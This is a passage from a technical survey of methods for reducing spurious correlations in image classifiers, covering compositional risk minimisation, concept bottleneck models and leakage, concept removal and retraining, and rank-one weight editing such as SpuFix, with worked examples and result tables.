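| Waterbird on land | *u* − *w* | 2 | absent | 77.6% |

A classifier that includes only the three training groups wrongly predicts "landbird", with a total probability of 53.2%. With the fourth group included, it gives "waterbird" a probability of 88.1%. The background no longer affects this probability, so it would be the same if the bird were on water.

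In realistic cases, the groups' constants *Z*(*z*) differ, and CRM has to find *B* for a group it has never seen. The correct value is log *Z*(*z*), which CRM estimates from the training images alone. For each image, it divides exp(−*E*₁ − *E*₂) for the missing group by the sum, over all the training groups, of the exponentials of their logits. It then averages the results and takes the logarithm. Images that are rare in training but would suit the missing group therefore have a large effect on the average, which may be unreliable if there are very few of them. When Mahajan and colleagues left out this estimate and used the learned corrections, worst-group accuracy fell from 78.7% to 55.7% on Waterbirds and from 81.8% to 58.9% on CelebA.

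### Which combinations the proof covers

Mahajan and colleagues prove that CRM gives the correct probabilities for a missing combination if the images follow the additive formula, the classifier has learned the probabilities of the training groups exactly, the assumed shares of the groups at test time are right, and the missing combination lies in what they call the *discrete affine hull* of the training combinations.

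To check the last condition, write each combination as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry for every attribute value. With the entries in the order waterbird, landbird, water, land, a waterbird on land is (1, 0, 0, 1). The combination qualifies if this list is a weighted sum of the training lists and the weights add up to 1. Weights can be negative. In the example above they are 1, −1 and 1:

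(0, 1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0, 1).

If both exceptions are missing, as in the second column of the AutoBackSwap table, only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land remain, and the condition fails. The "waterbird" entry would require all the weight on the first group, but the "land" entry would require all of it on the second. Mahajan and colleagues also prove that the condition is necessary, so no other classifier could avoid it under the same assumptions.

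The buses and trucks satisfy the condition, although four of their eight combinations are missing. The list for a red truck in the city equals half the list for "red bus, city", minus half of "white bus, countryside", plus half of "red truck, countryside", plus half of "white truck, city". The other three missing combinations work the same way. So if every image has labels for vehicle, colour and background, and the three contribute separately to how the image looks, the four training groups contain enough information to undo the accidental combination.

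The required share of combinations becomes tiny as the number of attributes grows. For *m* attributes with *d* values each, about 2*c*(*md* + *d* log *d*) randomly chosen combinations are enough to cover all *d*^*m* of them with probability above 1 − 1/*c*, if *d* is large enough. For ten attributes with 100 values each and *c* = 10, this is roughly 29,000 combinations out of 10²⁰. The theorem gives the number of combinations, not images, and each combination needs enough images for the classifier to learn it well.

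To test CRM, Mahajan and colleagues removed one group at a time from the training and validation sets and averaged the results. They compared CRM with Group DRO and with logit correction, which adjusts the logits for how common each group is. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, all groups | Waterbirds, one removed | CelebA, all groups | CelebA, one removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
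| Ordinary training | 62.3% | 43.0% | 52.0% | 39.0% |
| Group DRO | 87.3% | 42.3% | 91.0% | 67.8% |
| Logit correction | 88.7% | 75.5% | 90.0% | 57.4% |
| CRM | 86.0% | 78.7% | 89.0% | 81.8% |

CRM has an advantage only when a group is missing, and that advantage grows with the number of attributes. On a version of CelebA with five attributes, CRM led the next best method by 28.9 points, compared with 14 points for two attributes. On NICO++, a dataset with up to 360 groups, CRM reached only 40.3%, against 35.3% for ordinary training, with a standard error of 4.3 points.

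### Generating the missing images

The same additive assumption can be built into an image generator. In *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) removed all blond women from CelebA and trained a diffusion model on the remaining images. Diffusion models produce images by removing noise step by step. They then used the model to generate blond women. An ordinary diffusion model had learned the false association between blond hair and men, and some of the "blond women" it generated had beards.

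At each step, a diffusion model computes a direction *s* in which to change the image, given a description. Gaudi and colleagues added a penalty on the size of

*s*(blond, woman) − *s*(blond) − *s*(woman) + *s*(no description).

This is the two-part AND interaction from the previous section, applied to the generator's directions instead of a class score. When it is zero, "blond" changes the image in the same way for men and women, so the model can transfer what it has learned from blond men. Penalizing one chosen interaction is practical here because the description already includes the attributes, so nobody has to mark where they appear in the image.

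Gaudi and colleagues then trained a classifier on 20,000 generated images that covered all four combinations. Its worst-group accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 55.8% for one trained on images from the ordinary diffusion model. They took the figures for classifiers trained on real photographs, 4.0% for ordinary training and 73.3% for CRM, from Mahajan and colleagues' work, so comparisons with those figures are less reliable than the comparison between the two generators. The classifier trained on the 20,000 generated images had lower overall accuracy than CRM, at 84.1% against 93.0%.

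### Red cars and red backgrounds

Sometimes the goal is to recognise a combination that is missing from the examples. *Composite Concept Extraction through Backdooring* (Ghosh, Harikumar et al., 2024) tries to find red cars without any examples of red cars. It uses ten images of other red things, such as strawberries, and ten images of cars that are not red.

A classifier that separates the two sets can succeed by detecting red anywhere in the image. To test this, Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 create images of a blue car, a yellow car and a white car, each against a red background. An ordinary classifier, which started from a network that already recognised cars, gave each image a probability above 0.99 of showing a red car. It had learned to detect red but not to connect the colour to the car.

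Ghosh and colleagues' own method gave the same images a probability below 0.001. It uses a technique from *backdoor attacks*, in which an attacker trains a network to respond to a hidden mark. They put a small checkerboard in the corner of all twenty examples, then trained the network to assign the marked red objects to a new class, "red car", and the marked cars that were not red to the old class, "car". At the same time, they continued training it on unmarked images with their usual labels so that it would keep the features it already had. To check whether a car is red, a user adds the checkerboard and sees which class the network assigns.

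Three images show that the ordinary classifier can fail in this way, but they provide little evidence of how often it would fail or how reliable the alternative is. The training examples also don't make the new "red car" class depend on a car being present, since a strawberry with a checkerboard counts as a "red car" during training. The user supplies that part of the concept by applying the test only to cars. In a separate experiment with images from the internet, the score for ranking red cars above other cars depended on the choice of red objects. It was 0.96 out of 1 when the objects belonged to classes that the network already knew, and 0.79 when they did not.

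## Classifiers with an explicit rule for combining concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* first scores a fixed set of named concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "black wings", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. This makes the concepts it combines explicit, whereas in an ordinary network researchers have to infer them from its neurons or scores.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn an existing network into such a model. They resize one layer so that it has one neuron per concept, and add a loss that trains each neuron to match human labels for its concept. Their main image test used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for 112 attributes. The final step can learn from the human labels (independent training) or from the scores of an already trained concept layer (sequential training). In joint training, the concept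 layer and the final step learn together, so the class loss can also change the concept scores. The three versions misclassified 24.0%, 24.3% and 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, but they let a user correct a wrong concept score and see how the prediction changes.

For bird classification, the final step is a single linear layer, so each class's logit is a weighted sum of the concept scores, and anyone can read off how much "webbed feet" counts towards "albatross". But the layer has no interactions between the scores, so it cannot learn an accidental pair such as "red" and "city" or require the parts of an object to appear together. Koh and colleagues also compared a linear final step with a small non-linear network on a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays. Both were about equally accurate at first, but correcting the concept scores helped the linear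 version less, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

Named concepts offer some protection against irrelevant backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and the jointly trained bottleneck model 48.2%. A concept such as black wings occurs in many species, and therefore on many backgrounds, so the background is a poor guide to it. The background still seems to have affected the concept scores, because the error rate on individual concepts was 6.9%, compared with 3.1% on the original photographs.

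### Soft ANDs and soft ORs

Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, add interactions between named concepts while keeping the rule readable. Their classifier gets its concept scores from CLIP, by measuring how well an image matches a phrase such as "webbed feet", so nobody has to label concepts in the training images. It rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 and feeds the scores into eight *nodes*. With *u*ⱼ as the score of concept *j*, a node computes

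Σ *a*ⱼ*u*ⱼ + Σ over pairs *j*, *l* of [*b*ⱼₗ × min(*u*ⱼ, *u*ₗ) + *c*ⱼₗ × max(*u*ⱼ, *u*ₗ)].

The minimum is a soft AND, since it is high only when both scores are high, and the maximum is a soft OR, since it is high when either score is. Each node's weights are at least 0 and sum to 1, so its output stays between 0 and 1 and never falls when a concept score rises. The formula is a *2-additive Choquet integral*, which decision theorists use to combine criteria that overlap or reinforce each other. A second layer of the same kind combines the outputs of the eight nodes into class scores.

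Suppose that a node has a weight of 0.2 on water, 0.3 on beak and 0.5 on min(water, beak). For an image with a water score of 1 and a beak score of 0.4, it gives

0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.52.

The last term, 0.2, is the AND interaction between the two concepts if a hidden concept counts as a score of 0. A soft OR has the opposite interaction, −min(*u*, *v*), because max(*u*, *v*) = *u* + *v* − min(*u*, *v*). The interaction of a pair is thus (*b* − *c*) × min(*u*, *v*), so a pair with equal weights on its AND and its OR is purely additive.

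To summarise how much a concept matters to a node, Kazmierczak and colleagues use its *Shapley value*, a standard way of dividing a joint result among its contributors. Here it is the concept's own weight plus half the weight of every pair it belongs to:

Shapley(*j*) = *a*ⱼ + ½ Σ over *l* of (*b*ⱼₗ + *c*ⱼₗ).

In the example, water has a value of 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 and beak has 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55.

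The training loss is the usual classification loss plus 0.01 times the sum of all pair weights in the first layer. Since each node's weights sum to 1, this penalty moves weight from pairs to single concepts unless a pair helps enough with classification. The example node would add 0.005 to the loss. Like the losses of Deng and colleagues, this one penalises genuine and accidental pairs alike, but it acts on pairs of named concepts.

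Training tends to concentrate each node on a few related concepts. For a single layer whose outputs serve as class scores, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameter behind a weight is

(predicted probability − true label) × current weight × (value of the term − output).

A weight close to zero hardly changes during training, so concepts whose weights become small early on stay excluded. In a classifier for types of places, one node initially had most of its weight on "train" and then gradually gained weight on related concepts.

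On the same task, adding pair terms to a version with positive weights that sum to 1 barely changed its accuracy. Constraining the weights this way had a larger effect, raising accuracy from 56.9% to 64.9% in the version with pairs. But without negative weights, a node cannot use the absence of ears as evidence for a car. The number of weights per node is the square of the number of concepts, so the 57 concepts for Waterbirds need 3,249 weights, but 10,000 concepts would need 100 million. This rules out very large vocabularies such as the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders.

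### Removing a concept and its pairs

Kazmierczak and colleagues remove a concept after training by setting its own weight, and the weight of every pair that includes it, to zero in every node. They then multiply each node's remaining weights by a common factor so they sum to 1 again. In the example, removing water leaves only the weight of 0.3 on beak, which becomes 1, and the node's output is 0.4. The table shows why the pair's weight must also be removed.

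| Version of the node | Beak 0.4, water 1 | Beak 0.4, water 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Without water's own weight, rescaled | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Without water's own weight and the pair, rescaled | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If only the pair remained, the node would still score the same beak much lower on land. Removing both water and the pair makes the background irrelevant, as long as the beak score itself does not depend on it. The edit deletes 0.7 of the node's weight, which is more than water's Shapley value of 0.45, because the Shapley calculation assigns half of the pair's weight to beak.

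One could also set only the weight of min(red, city) in the formula to zero, which would remove an accidental combination but leave both concepts available. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested only the removal of whole concepts.

For Waterbirds, they removed nine of the 57 concepts: green, sea, river, lake, grass, rocks, trees, sky and blue. For CelebA, they removed 12 of 47, including "masculine face", "lipstick" and "beard". The table compares the results with those of other methods.

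| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOQOLATE, unedited | 84.6% | 46.5% ± 2.9 | 89.2% | 23.9% ± 2.7 |
| Trained without the spurious concepts | 88.4% | 60.3% ± 3.5 | 91.8% | 32.2% ± 1.5 |
| Concepts removed after training | 89.5% | 68.3% ± 10.1 | 92.4% | 37.8% ± 12.0 |
| Spurious directions removed from CLIP (better of two versions) | 88.6% | 64.1% ± 2.1 | 91.7% | 32.0% ± 3.3 |
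| Last-layer retraining (needs group labels) | 85.7% | 53.2% ± 8.8 | 87.0% | 37.9% ± 2.9 |
| Group DRO (needs group labels) | 82.1% | 67.3% ± 9.5 | 85.5% | 47.2% ± 3.2 |

Removing spurious concepts after training works about as well as Group DRO on Waterbirds but clearly worse on CelebA. It needs no group labels or retraining, but someone has to know which concepts are spurious, and here the researchers took them from the dataset definitions. The competing methods also did much worse than in other studies. Last-layer retraining had 53.2% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group here, compared with 90.7% in Roder and Schweighofer's tests, so the claim of equal performance on Waterbirds holds only for this setup.

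The results of removal varied widely between runs, which Kazmierczak and colleagues attribute to the small size of the worst group. Rescaling may also contribute. If a node had 99% of its weight on "lake" and its pairs, rescaling after their removal would multiply the remaining weights by a hundred, so the output would depend on weights that training had reduced to nearly zero.

The classifier in the second row of the table had no concept called "lake" or "trees", yet its accuracy in the worst group was still 28 points below its average. Some of the birds in that group may be harder to recognise, or the scores of the bird concepts may contain information about the background.

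### Why deletion is not enough

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) tests deleting concepts from two other classifiers. Post-hoc CBM scores phrases with CLIP and combines the scores in a linear layer with few non-zero weights. PIP-Net learns concepts from the training images and presents each one as a set of similar image patches. Six computer science students marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task.

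Deleting the marked concepts raised PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 71.9% to 74.4%, but lowered Post-hoc CBM's from 25.8% to 13.9%. Enouen and Galhotra write that deletion can fail because the remaining concepts may partly encode the deleted ones, or because a classifier that depended heavily on the deleted concepts may have too little information left. The second problem was probably severe for Post-hoc CBM, which used only about 10 to 30 concepts. Deleting "lake" and "harbor" from a linear layer also lowers the "waterbird" logit on all images that showed them, and nothing offsets the loss. CHOQOLATE's rescaling does offset it, which may partly explain why deletion worked better there.

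Ordinary retraining after deletion does not solve the problem, because the training data still reward any sign of the background. When Enouen and Galhotra retrained Post-hoc CBM in this way, "water" and "bamboo" appeared among its most important concepts. Their own method, CBDebug, uses the experts' marks to change the training data:

1. **Label.** Run the original classifier on every training image and record its scores for the marked concepts. These scores take the place of background labels.
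2. **Reweight.** Make a second copy of these records with the class labels shuffled, so that class and background are unrelated. Train a predictor to estimate the probability η that a given record comes from the shuffled copy, and give the image a weight of η/(1 − η).
3. **Augment.** Choose images with low weights more often, and mix in a picture of a marked concept without changing the label. A waterbird on water might get a faint overlay of bamboo. For PIP-Net, paste in patches instead.
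4. **Retrain** the classifier on the weighted and altered images.

The group sizes in Waterbirds show what the weights should be. Of the training images, 23.2% show waterbirds and 74.1% have land backgrounds, so shuffling would produce about 825 waterbirds on land instead of the actual 56. With exact background labels, each of those 56 images should get a weight of 825/56, or 14.7. The last column gives the average weights that CBDebug assigned using one student's marks.

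| Group | Training images | Expected after shuffling | Ideal weight | CBDebug's average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,729 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 953 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 825 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 288 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The order is right, but the rare groups get only about half the weight they should, presumably because the concept scores are an imperfect guide to the background. Even so, worst-group accuracy improved in all four tests with human feedback:

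| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Deletion only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Reweighting without augmentation | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

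Post-hoc CBM's 26-point gain on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 16, and reweighting alone did slightly better there. Pairs of students who marked the same model agreed on 98% of PIP-Net's concepts for Waterbirds but only 51% of Post-hoc CBM's, so image patches seem easier to judge than phrases. Enouen and Galhotra also used a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to mark concepts. On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

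Marking a concept removes it from all classes at once, which suits a task like Waterbirds. In ImageNet, marking "water" to stop the classifier from using it to recognize otters would also remove it from "lakeshore", where it is relevant.

### What the scores contain besides the concept

Deleting "water" works only if the score called "beak" measures only the beak. The main objection to concept bottleneck models is that their scores carry information about things other than the named concepts, a problem known as *leakage*. Suppose the classifier gives the same beak a score of 0.4 on water and 0.2 on land. After "water" is deleted, the example node still outputs 0.4 for one image and 0.2 for the other, so the background still affects the result. If water raises the beak score only when a beak is visible, the two concepts also interact, even though the formula no longer contains a pair. A linear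 final layer can hide an interaction in the same way.

CLIP's scores mix concepts. Kazmierczak and colleagues found that the score for a cat's "tail" is high even in photographs that show only the face. Their list of legitimate bird concepts for Waterbirds includes "melodious song", which a photograph cannot show, so its score must come from something else in the image.

Leakage also occurs when people supply the concept labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using a dataset with no fours or fives, so the correct label for both concepts was always "no". A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. It was right 69% of the time, when it should have been right only half the time if the scores carried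 no information about the digit. The scores reflect how much an image resembles a 4 or a 5, and some digits come closer than others, so even very low scores contain information about the digit. The first network had never seen the odd-or-even labels, so the leak did not come from training the two networks together.

Joint training can make leakage worse. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, graded knee X-rays using one concept at a time. A predictor given the concept's true value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, so their single concept score must have contained information beyond the concept. With sequential training, the errors were mostly close to those of the predictor given true values.

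In the same study, heatmaps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. This is weaker evidence, since Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that heatmap methods may be unsuited to the purpose. The labels could also be responsible, because Koh and colleagues had used a majority vote to give all birds of a species the same attributes. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues that such labels are inaccurate for individual images, and recommends marking a concept only where it is visible. If the legs are hidden but the label still gives their colour, the network has to infer the colour from the rest of the picture.

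One remedy is to round every concept score to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data where the concepts carry no information about the class, and accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a lot of information about an image. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalises the information that passes from the image to the concept scores, which reduced two measures of leakage and raised accuracy on both concepts and classes.

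However, a model can get a low leakage score by bypassing its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than the concept's true value does. The score was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM's score is low because it predicts the class directly from the image.

### Can leakage be harmless?

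*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that some leakage is necessary. A list of concepts rarely contains everything needed to identify a class, so a model limited to the list will be inaccurate. With only 22 bird concepts, a model with little leakage identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A *hybrid* model, which also passes 500 unnamed numbers to the final layer, identified 73.3% correctly and predicted the concepts almost as well.

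The hybrid model also responded well to corrections because of an extra loss that trains it to predict the class when all concept scores have their true values. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as two copies of the low-leakage model shared. Without the extra loss, the average was 2.0.

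Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if the unnamed part of the model preserves whatever the image reveals about the class beyond the concepts, and if the information about each concept stays in the part that a correction changes. Neither condition separates information about a bird from information about its background. In the Waterbirds training set, the lake helps predict the class, so a model could store information about it among the unnamed numbers, where users could not find it by name and delete it. Espinosa Zarlenga considers the worry about such shortcuts legitimate, but treats it as a problem of neural networks in general and does not try to refute it.

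The conditions do not guarantee that corrections help, either. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, proved that correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount even when one condition holds exactly and the other almost exactly. A correction changes the concept score but leaves the unnamed numbers as they were, and the final layer may never have received that combination in training, as with the otter on the lawn.

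Users will rarely check every concept, so Verghese and colleagues also measured the error after only some corrections. They trained hybrid models on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average error slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the error was higher at some point than with no corrections. These increases were small. A further loss, which penalises any correction that makes the prediction worse, cut the largest increases by 93% on average, but 51.4% of the orders still had at least one harmful stage.

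## Editing the weights

Editing a network's weights changes how it treats a concept in every later image, without full retraining, whereas a user's correction to a concept score changes the prediction for only one image. An ordinary classifier has no list of named concepts, so the researcher first has to find where the network represents the concept.

### Making snow count as road

ImageNet has few photographs of vehicles on snowy roads, and classifiers trained on it often misclassify them. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) changed a network to process a snowy road like an ordinary one. They adapted a method that Bau and colleagues had developed for image generators, where it could turn every dome into a tree.

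The method treats one layer of the network as a memory. At each position in the image, the layer takes in a list of numbers, the *key*, and puts out another list, the *value*. In the simplest case it multiplies the key *k* by a table of weights *W*, so the value is *Wk*. The edit changes *W* so that the key for one concept produces the value for another:

1. Take a photograph that contains the concept, here a police van on a road, and mark the road by hand.
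2. Make a copy in which a snow texture replaces the road.
3. Run the copy through the network up to the chosen layer and record the keys at the marked positions. These are the keys for snow.
4. Run the original photograph through the layer and record the values at the same positions. These are the values for road.
5. Change the layer's weights so that the snow keys produce the road values.

Many changes to the weights would achieve the last step, and most of them would disturb other concepts. The method therefore allows only one kind of change:

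minimise over Λ: Σ over positions (*i*, *j*) in *S* of ‖*v*\*ᵢⱼ − *f*(*k*\*ᵢⱼ; *W*′)‖, where *W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*d*)ᵀ.

*S* is the set of marked positions, *k*\* are the snow keys, *v*\* are the road values, and *f* is the layer, including its non-linear step. The vector *d* is the main direction of the snow keys. *C* is the sum of *kk*ᵀ over keys from a large set of images, so it reflects which directions are common. The optimisation is over the vector Λ alone. For any key *k*, the weighted sums change by Λ times the number *d*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*. This is called a rank-one update, because the change is in the same direction for every key and only the amount differs.

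Suppose a key has two entries, one for a grainy texture and one for whiteness. Snow has the key (1, 1) and a white wall has (0, 1). Whiteness is common in other images and graininess is rare, so *C* has 1 and 100 on its diagonal and, for simplicity, zeros elsewhere. If *d* is (1, 1), then *C*⁻¹*d* is (1, 0.01). Snow gets 1.01 units of the change and the white wall gets 0.01. Without *C*, the wall would get half as much as the snow.

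When Santurkar and colleagues dropped the rank-one restriction, the edits corrected far fewer errors, probably because the weights overfitted to a handful of examples. Editing later layers worked better than editing earlier ones. In ResNets, each block adds its input to its output, so the old concept can bypass the edited layer. The team therefore edited only the last layer of a block and counted the added input as part of that layer's output.

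### Snowy roads and the word "iPod"

To test the snow edit, the team collected photographs of seven classes in snow, including fire trucks, school buses and motor scooters. They found about 20 for each class except traffic lights, which had nine. Editing VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, with the single police-van example lowered its error rate on several of these classes. Fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the altered photograph and its label, did not help, whether the team trained one layer or that layer and all the later ones.

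The edit could harm classes such as "ski", where snow is a useful cue. Of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, 246 contain snow, and accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, which is three fewer images classified correctly. The drop is small, but an average over 246 images would not show whether it was concentrated in one class.

The snow edit makes the classifier treat snow as road, but the classifier still relies on roads, so the edit wouldn't help with a fire truck on a lawn. The second test removed a cue, the written word "iPod", which causes typographic errors in CLIP. The team photographed six household objects with a handwritten "iPod" note attached. They then used one photograph of a teapot to edit CLIP so that the word produced the same values as a blank patch. This corrected all the errors, as did an edit based on a picture of a can opener with the word typed on it. Fine-tuning a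 single layer corrected only some of them. Fine-tuning the later layers as well corrected most, but the model then associated the word with teapots and did worse on photographs of real iPods.

The difference makes sense because fine-tuning uses the example's label and the edit does not. A network fine-tuned on an image of a teapot with the word "iPod" on it, labeled "teapot", can lower its loss by using the word as evidence for teapots, which would replace one spurious part with another.

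Both tests were small, so Santurkar and colleagues also used software to build a larger one. The software located concepts such as wheels or grass in existing photographs and repainted them in another style, such as wood, snow or graffiti. The team edited a network with three repainted images from one class and tested it on other classes that contain the same concept. They rejected any setting that lowered overall accuracy by more than 0.25%. Editing often reduced the errors in the other classes by more than 20 percentage points, while fine-tuning usually caused more errors there than it fixed.

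### Finding what a class depends on

The same repainting software can show which concepts a class depends on. The researcher repaints one concept wherever it appears in images of the class and records how much accuracy falls. For VGG16, repainting grass lowered accuracy on "croquet ball" by 25% and left "collie" unchanged. "Groom" depended on dresses, "race car" on roads, and "tench", a kind of fish, on people. The effects differed considerably between networks; repainting trees lowered accuracy on "three-toed sloth" by more than 30% for a ResNet-50 but by less than 5% for VGG16.

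The size of the drop also depends on the new style. Making plants floral hurt performance on "damselfly" 15% more than making them snowy, and graffiti generally caused larger drops than wood or metal. Part of a drop may therefore come from the new texture rather than the loss of the old one, just as grey masks can distort measured interactions. The method also repaints only one concept at a time, so if a score depends on two concepts together, each will look important, but the results won't show that they interact.

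### Splitting a logit into components

Mapping snow to road changes how the classifier uses snow for every class. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SpuFix, an edit that can remove a cue from one class and leave it available to the others.

SpuFix works on the last layer. For a class such as "hummingbird", multiply the activity of each neuron in the final hidden layer by its weight for that class. The products add up to the logit, apart from a constant. Across the training images of hummingbirds, some of these products rise and fall together, for example when a bird feeder is in view. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds such patterns as a set of perpendicular directions *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on. The contribution of direction *l* to the logit is

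α*ₗ*(*x*) = (sum of the entries of *vₗ*) × ⟨ψ(*x*) − ψ̄, *vₗ*⟩,

where ψ(*x*) is the list of products for image *x*, ψ̄ is its average over the class's training images, and the angle brackets multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The logit equals the sum of all the contributions plus a constant.

With only two neurons, suppose that an image's products exceed the class average by 2 and 1, and that the directions are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The first contributes 1.4 × 2.2 = 3.08 and the second 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08. Together they give 3, as they should. If a person has marked the first direction as a bird feeder, SpuFix subtracts the 3.08. In general, the new logit is

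*f*(*x*) − Σ over spurious directions *l* of max(α*ₗ*(*x*), 0).

Because of the maximum, this is technically a small addition to the last layer rather than a change to its stored weights, but it is just as permanent.

The team used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input to find the spurious directions. In such a network, adjusting the pixels of a grey image to raise α*ₗ* produces a recognisable picture of what the direction responds to. For each class, they kept the ten directions whose pictures the network assigned to that class with the highest confidence. A machine learning researcher then looked at each picture together with five training images and their heatmaps, and marked the direction as spurious if all of them pointed to something other than the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for ImageNet. After a second person checked the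 results, 322 spurious directions in 233 classes remained.

That is fewer than the 630 spurious features that Singla and Feizi found in *Salient ImageNet* (2022), which is unsurprising because the stricter criterion requires a spurious cue to be strong enough to trigger the class by itself. But the directions also exposed cues that the earlier search through single neurons missed, such as graffiti for "freight car" and leaves for "koala". *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* deals with the graffiti cue by ablating a feature while the network runs.

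SpuFix removes only positive contributions, measured relative to the class average. The formula implies that it works best on cues that appear in a minority of the training images. Suppose that a feeder adds 4 points to the logit and appears in 15% of hummingbird photographs. The average is 0.6, so the contribution is 3.4 with a feeder and −0.6 without one. The edit changes the 3.4 to 0 and leaves the −0.6, which shrinks the feeder's effect from 4 points to 0.6. If the feeder appeared in 90% of the photographs, the contributions would be 0.4 and −3.6, and the edit would shrink the effect only to 3.6 points.

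### Flags without flagpoles

Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set called Spurious ImageNet to measure dependence on these cues. For each of 100 classes, it has 75 real photographs that show the spurious cue but not the object, such as a feeder without a hummingbird. Two people confirmed that the object was absent. The score for a class is the probability that the classifier gives a higher probability for that class to a random photograph of the object than to a random photograph of the cue alone. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The table gives the average score over the 100 classes, along with ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

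| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after SpuFix | Score before | Score after SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50, used for the labelling | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.8% | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| BEiT-L, pretrained on more classes | 88.6% | 88.6% | 0.921 | 0.927 |

The last four networks needed no new labelling. For each spurious direction in the robust network, the team found the direction in the other network that varied most closely with it across the class's training images, and removed that direction. The gains were smaller, probably because the matching is imperfect and these networks had less room to improve.

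Scores for some classes changed much more than the average. For "flagpole", the robust network's score rose from 0.279 to 0.819. Before the edit, the network usually assigned a higher "flagpole" probability to a flag without a pole than to a photograph of a real flagpole.

The measure is somewhat circular because the team selected the test photographs partly by their α values, which SpuFix removes, and kept only those that at least two of four classifiers had got wrong. They therefore collected another ten photographs each of feeders, canal-side buildings and American flags without using any network. The robust network classified 6 of the feeders as "hummingbird", 8 of the buildings as "gondola" and 7 of the flags as "flagpole". After SpuFix, these counts fell to 3, 4 and 0. Thirty photographs are not many, but the effect is clearly not just a product of the selection.

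A network can also score well and still make many errors, because the score compares probabilities and ignores which class the network ranks first. One large ConvNeXt scored 0.93 on "quill" and still classified more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting as quills. Some of these errors are hard to blame on the network. ImageNet's 1,000 classes do not include "bird feeder", so a picture of only a feeder has no correct label. Photographs of bees on a feeder are clearer failures, because "bee" is a class and the robust network still predicted "hummingbird". Pretraining on a larger list of classes that includes feeders and flags raised one vision transformer's score from 0.850 to 0.917.

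SpuFix is well suited to cues that several classes share. Jets of water appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so classifiers misclassify many fountains as fireboats. SpuFix can stop the jet from counting toward "fireboat" while still letting it count toward "fountain".

### Changing a single weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change even less, with one last-layer weight per class. They copy the network and retrain only the copy's last layer to recognise the spurious cue, such as a water background. A formula based on activity and gradients then picks out the connection that matters most for recognising the cue. In the original network, they replace the weight *wⱼ* of the same connection with

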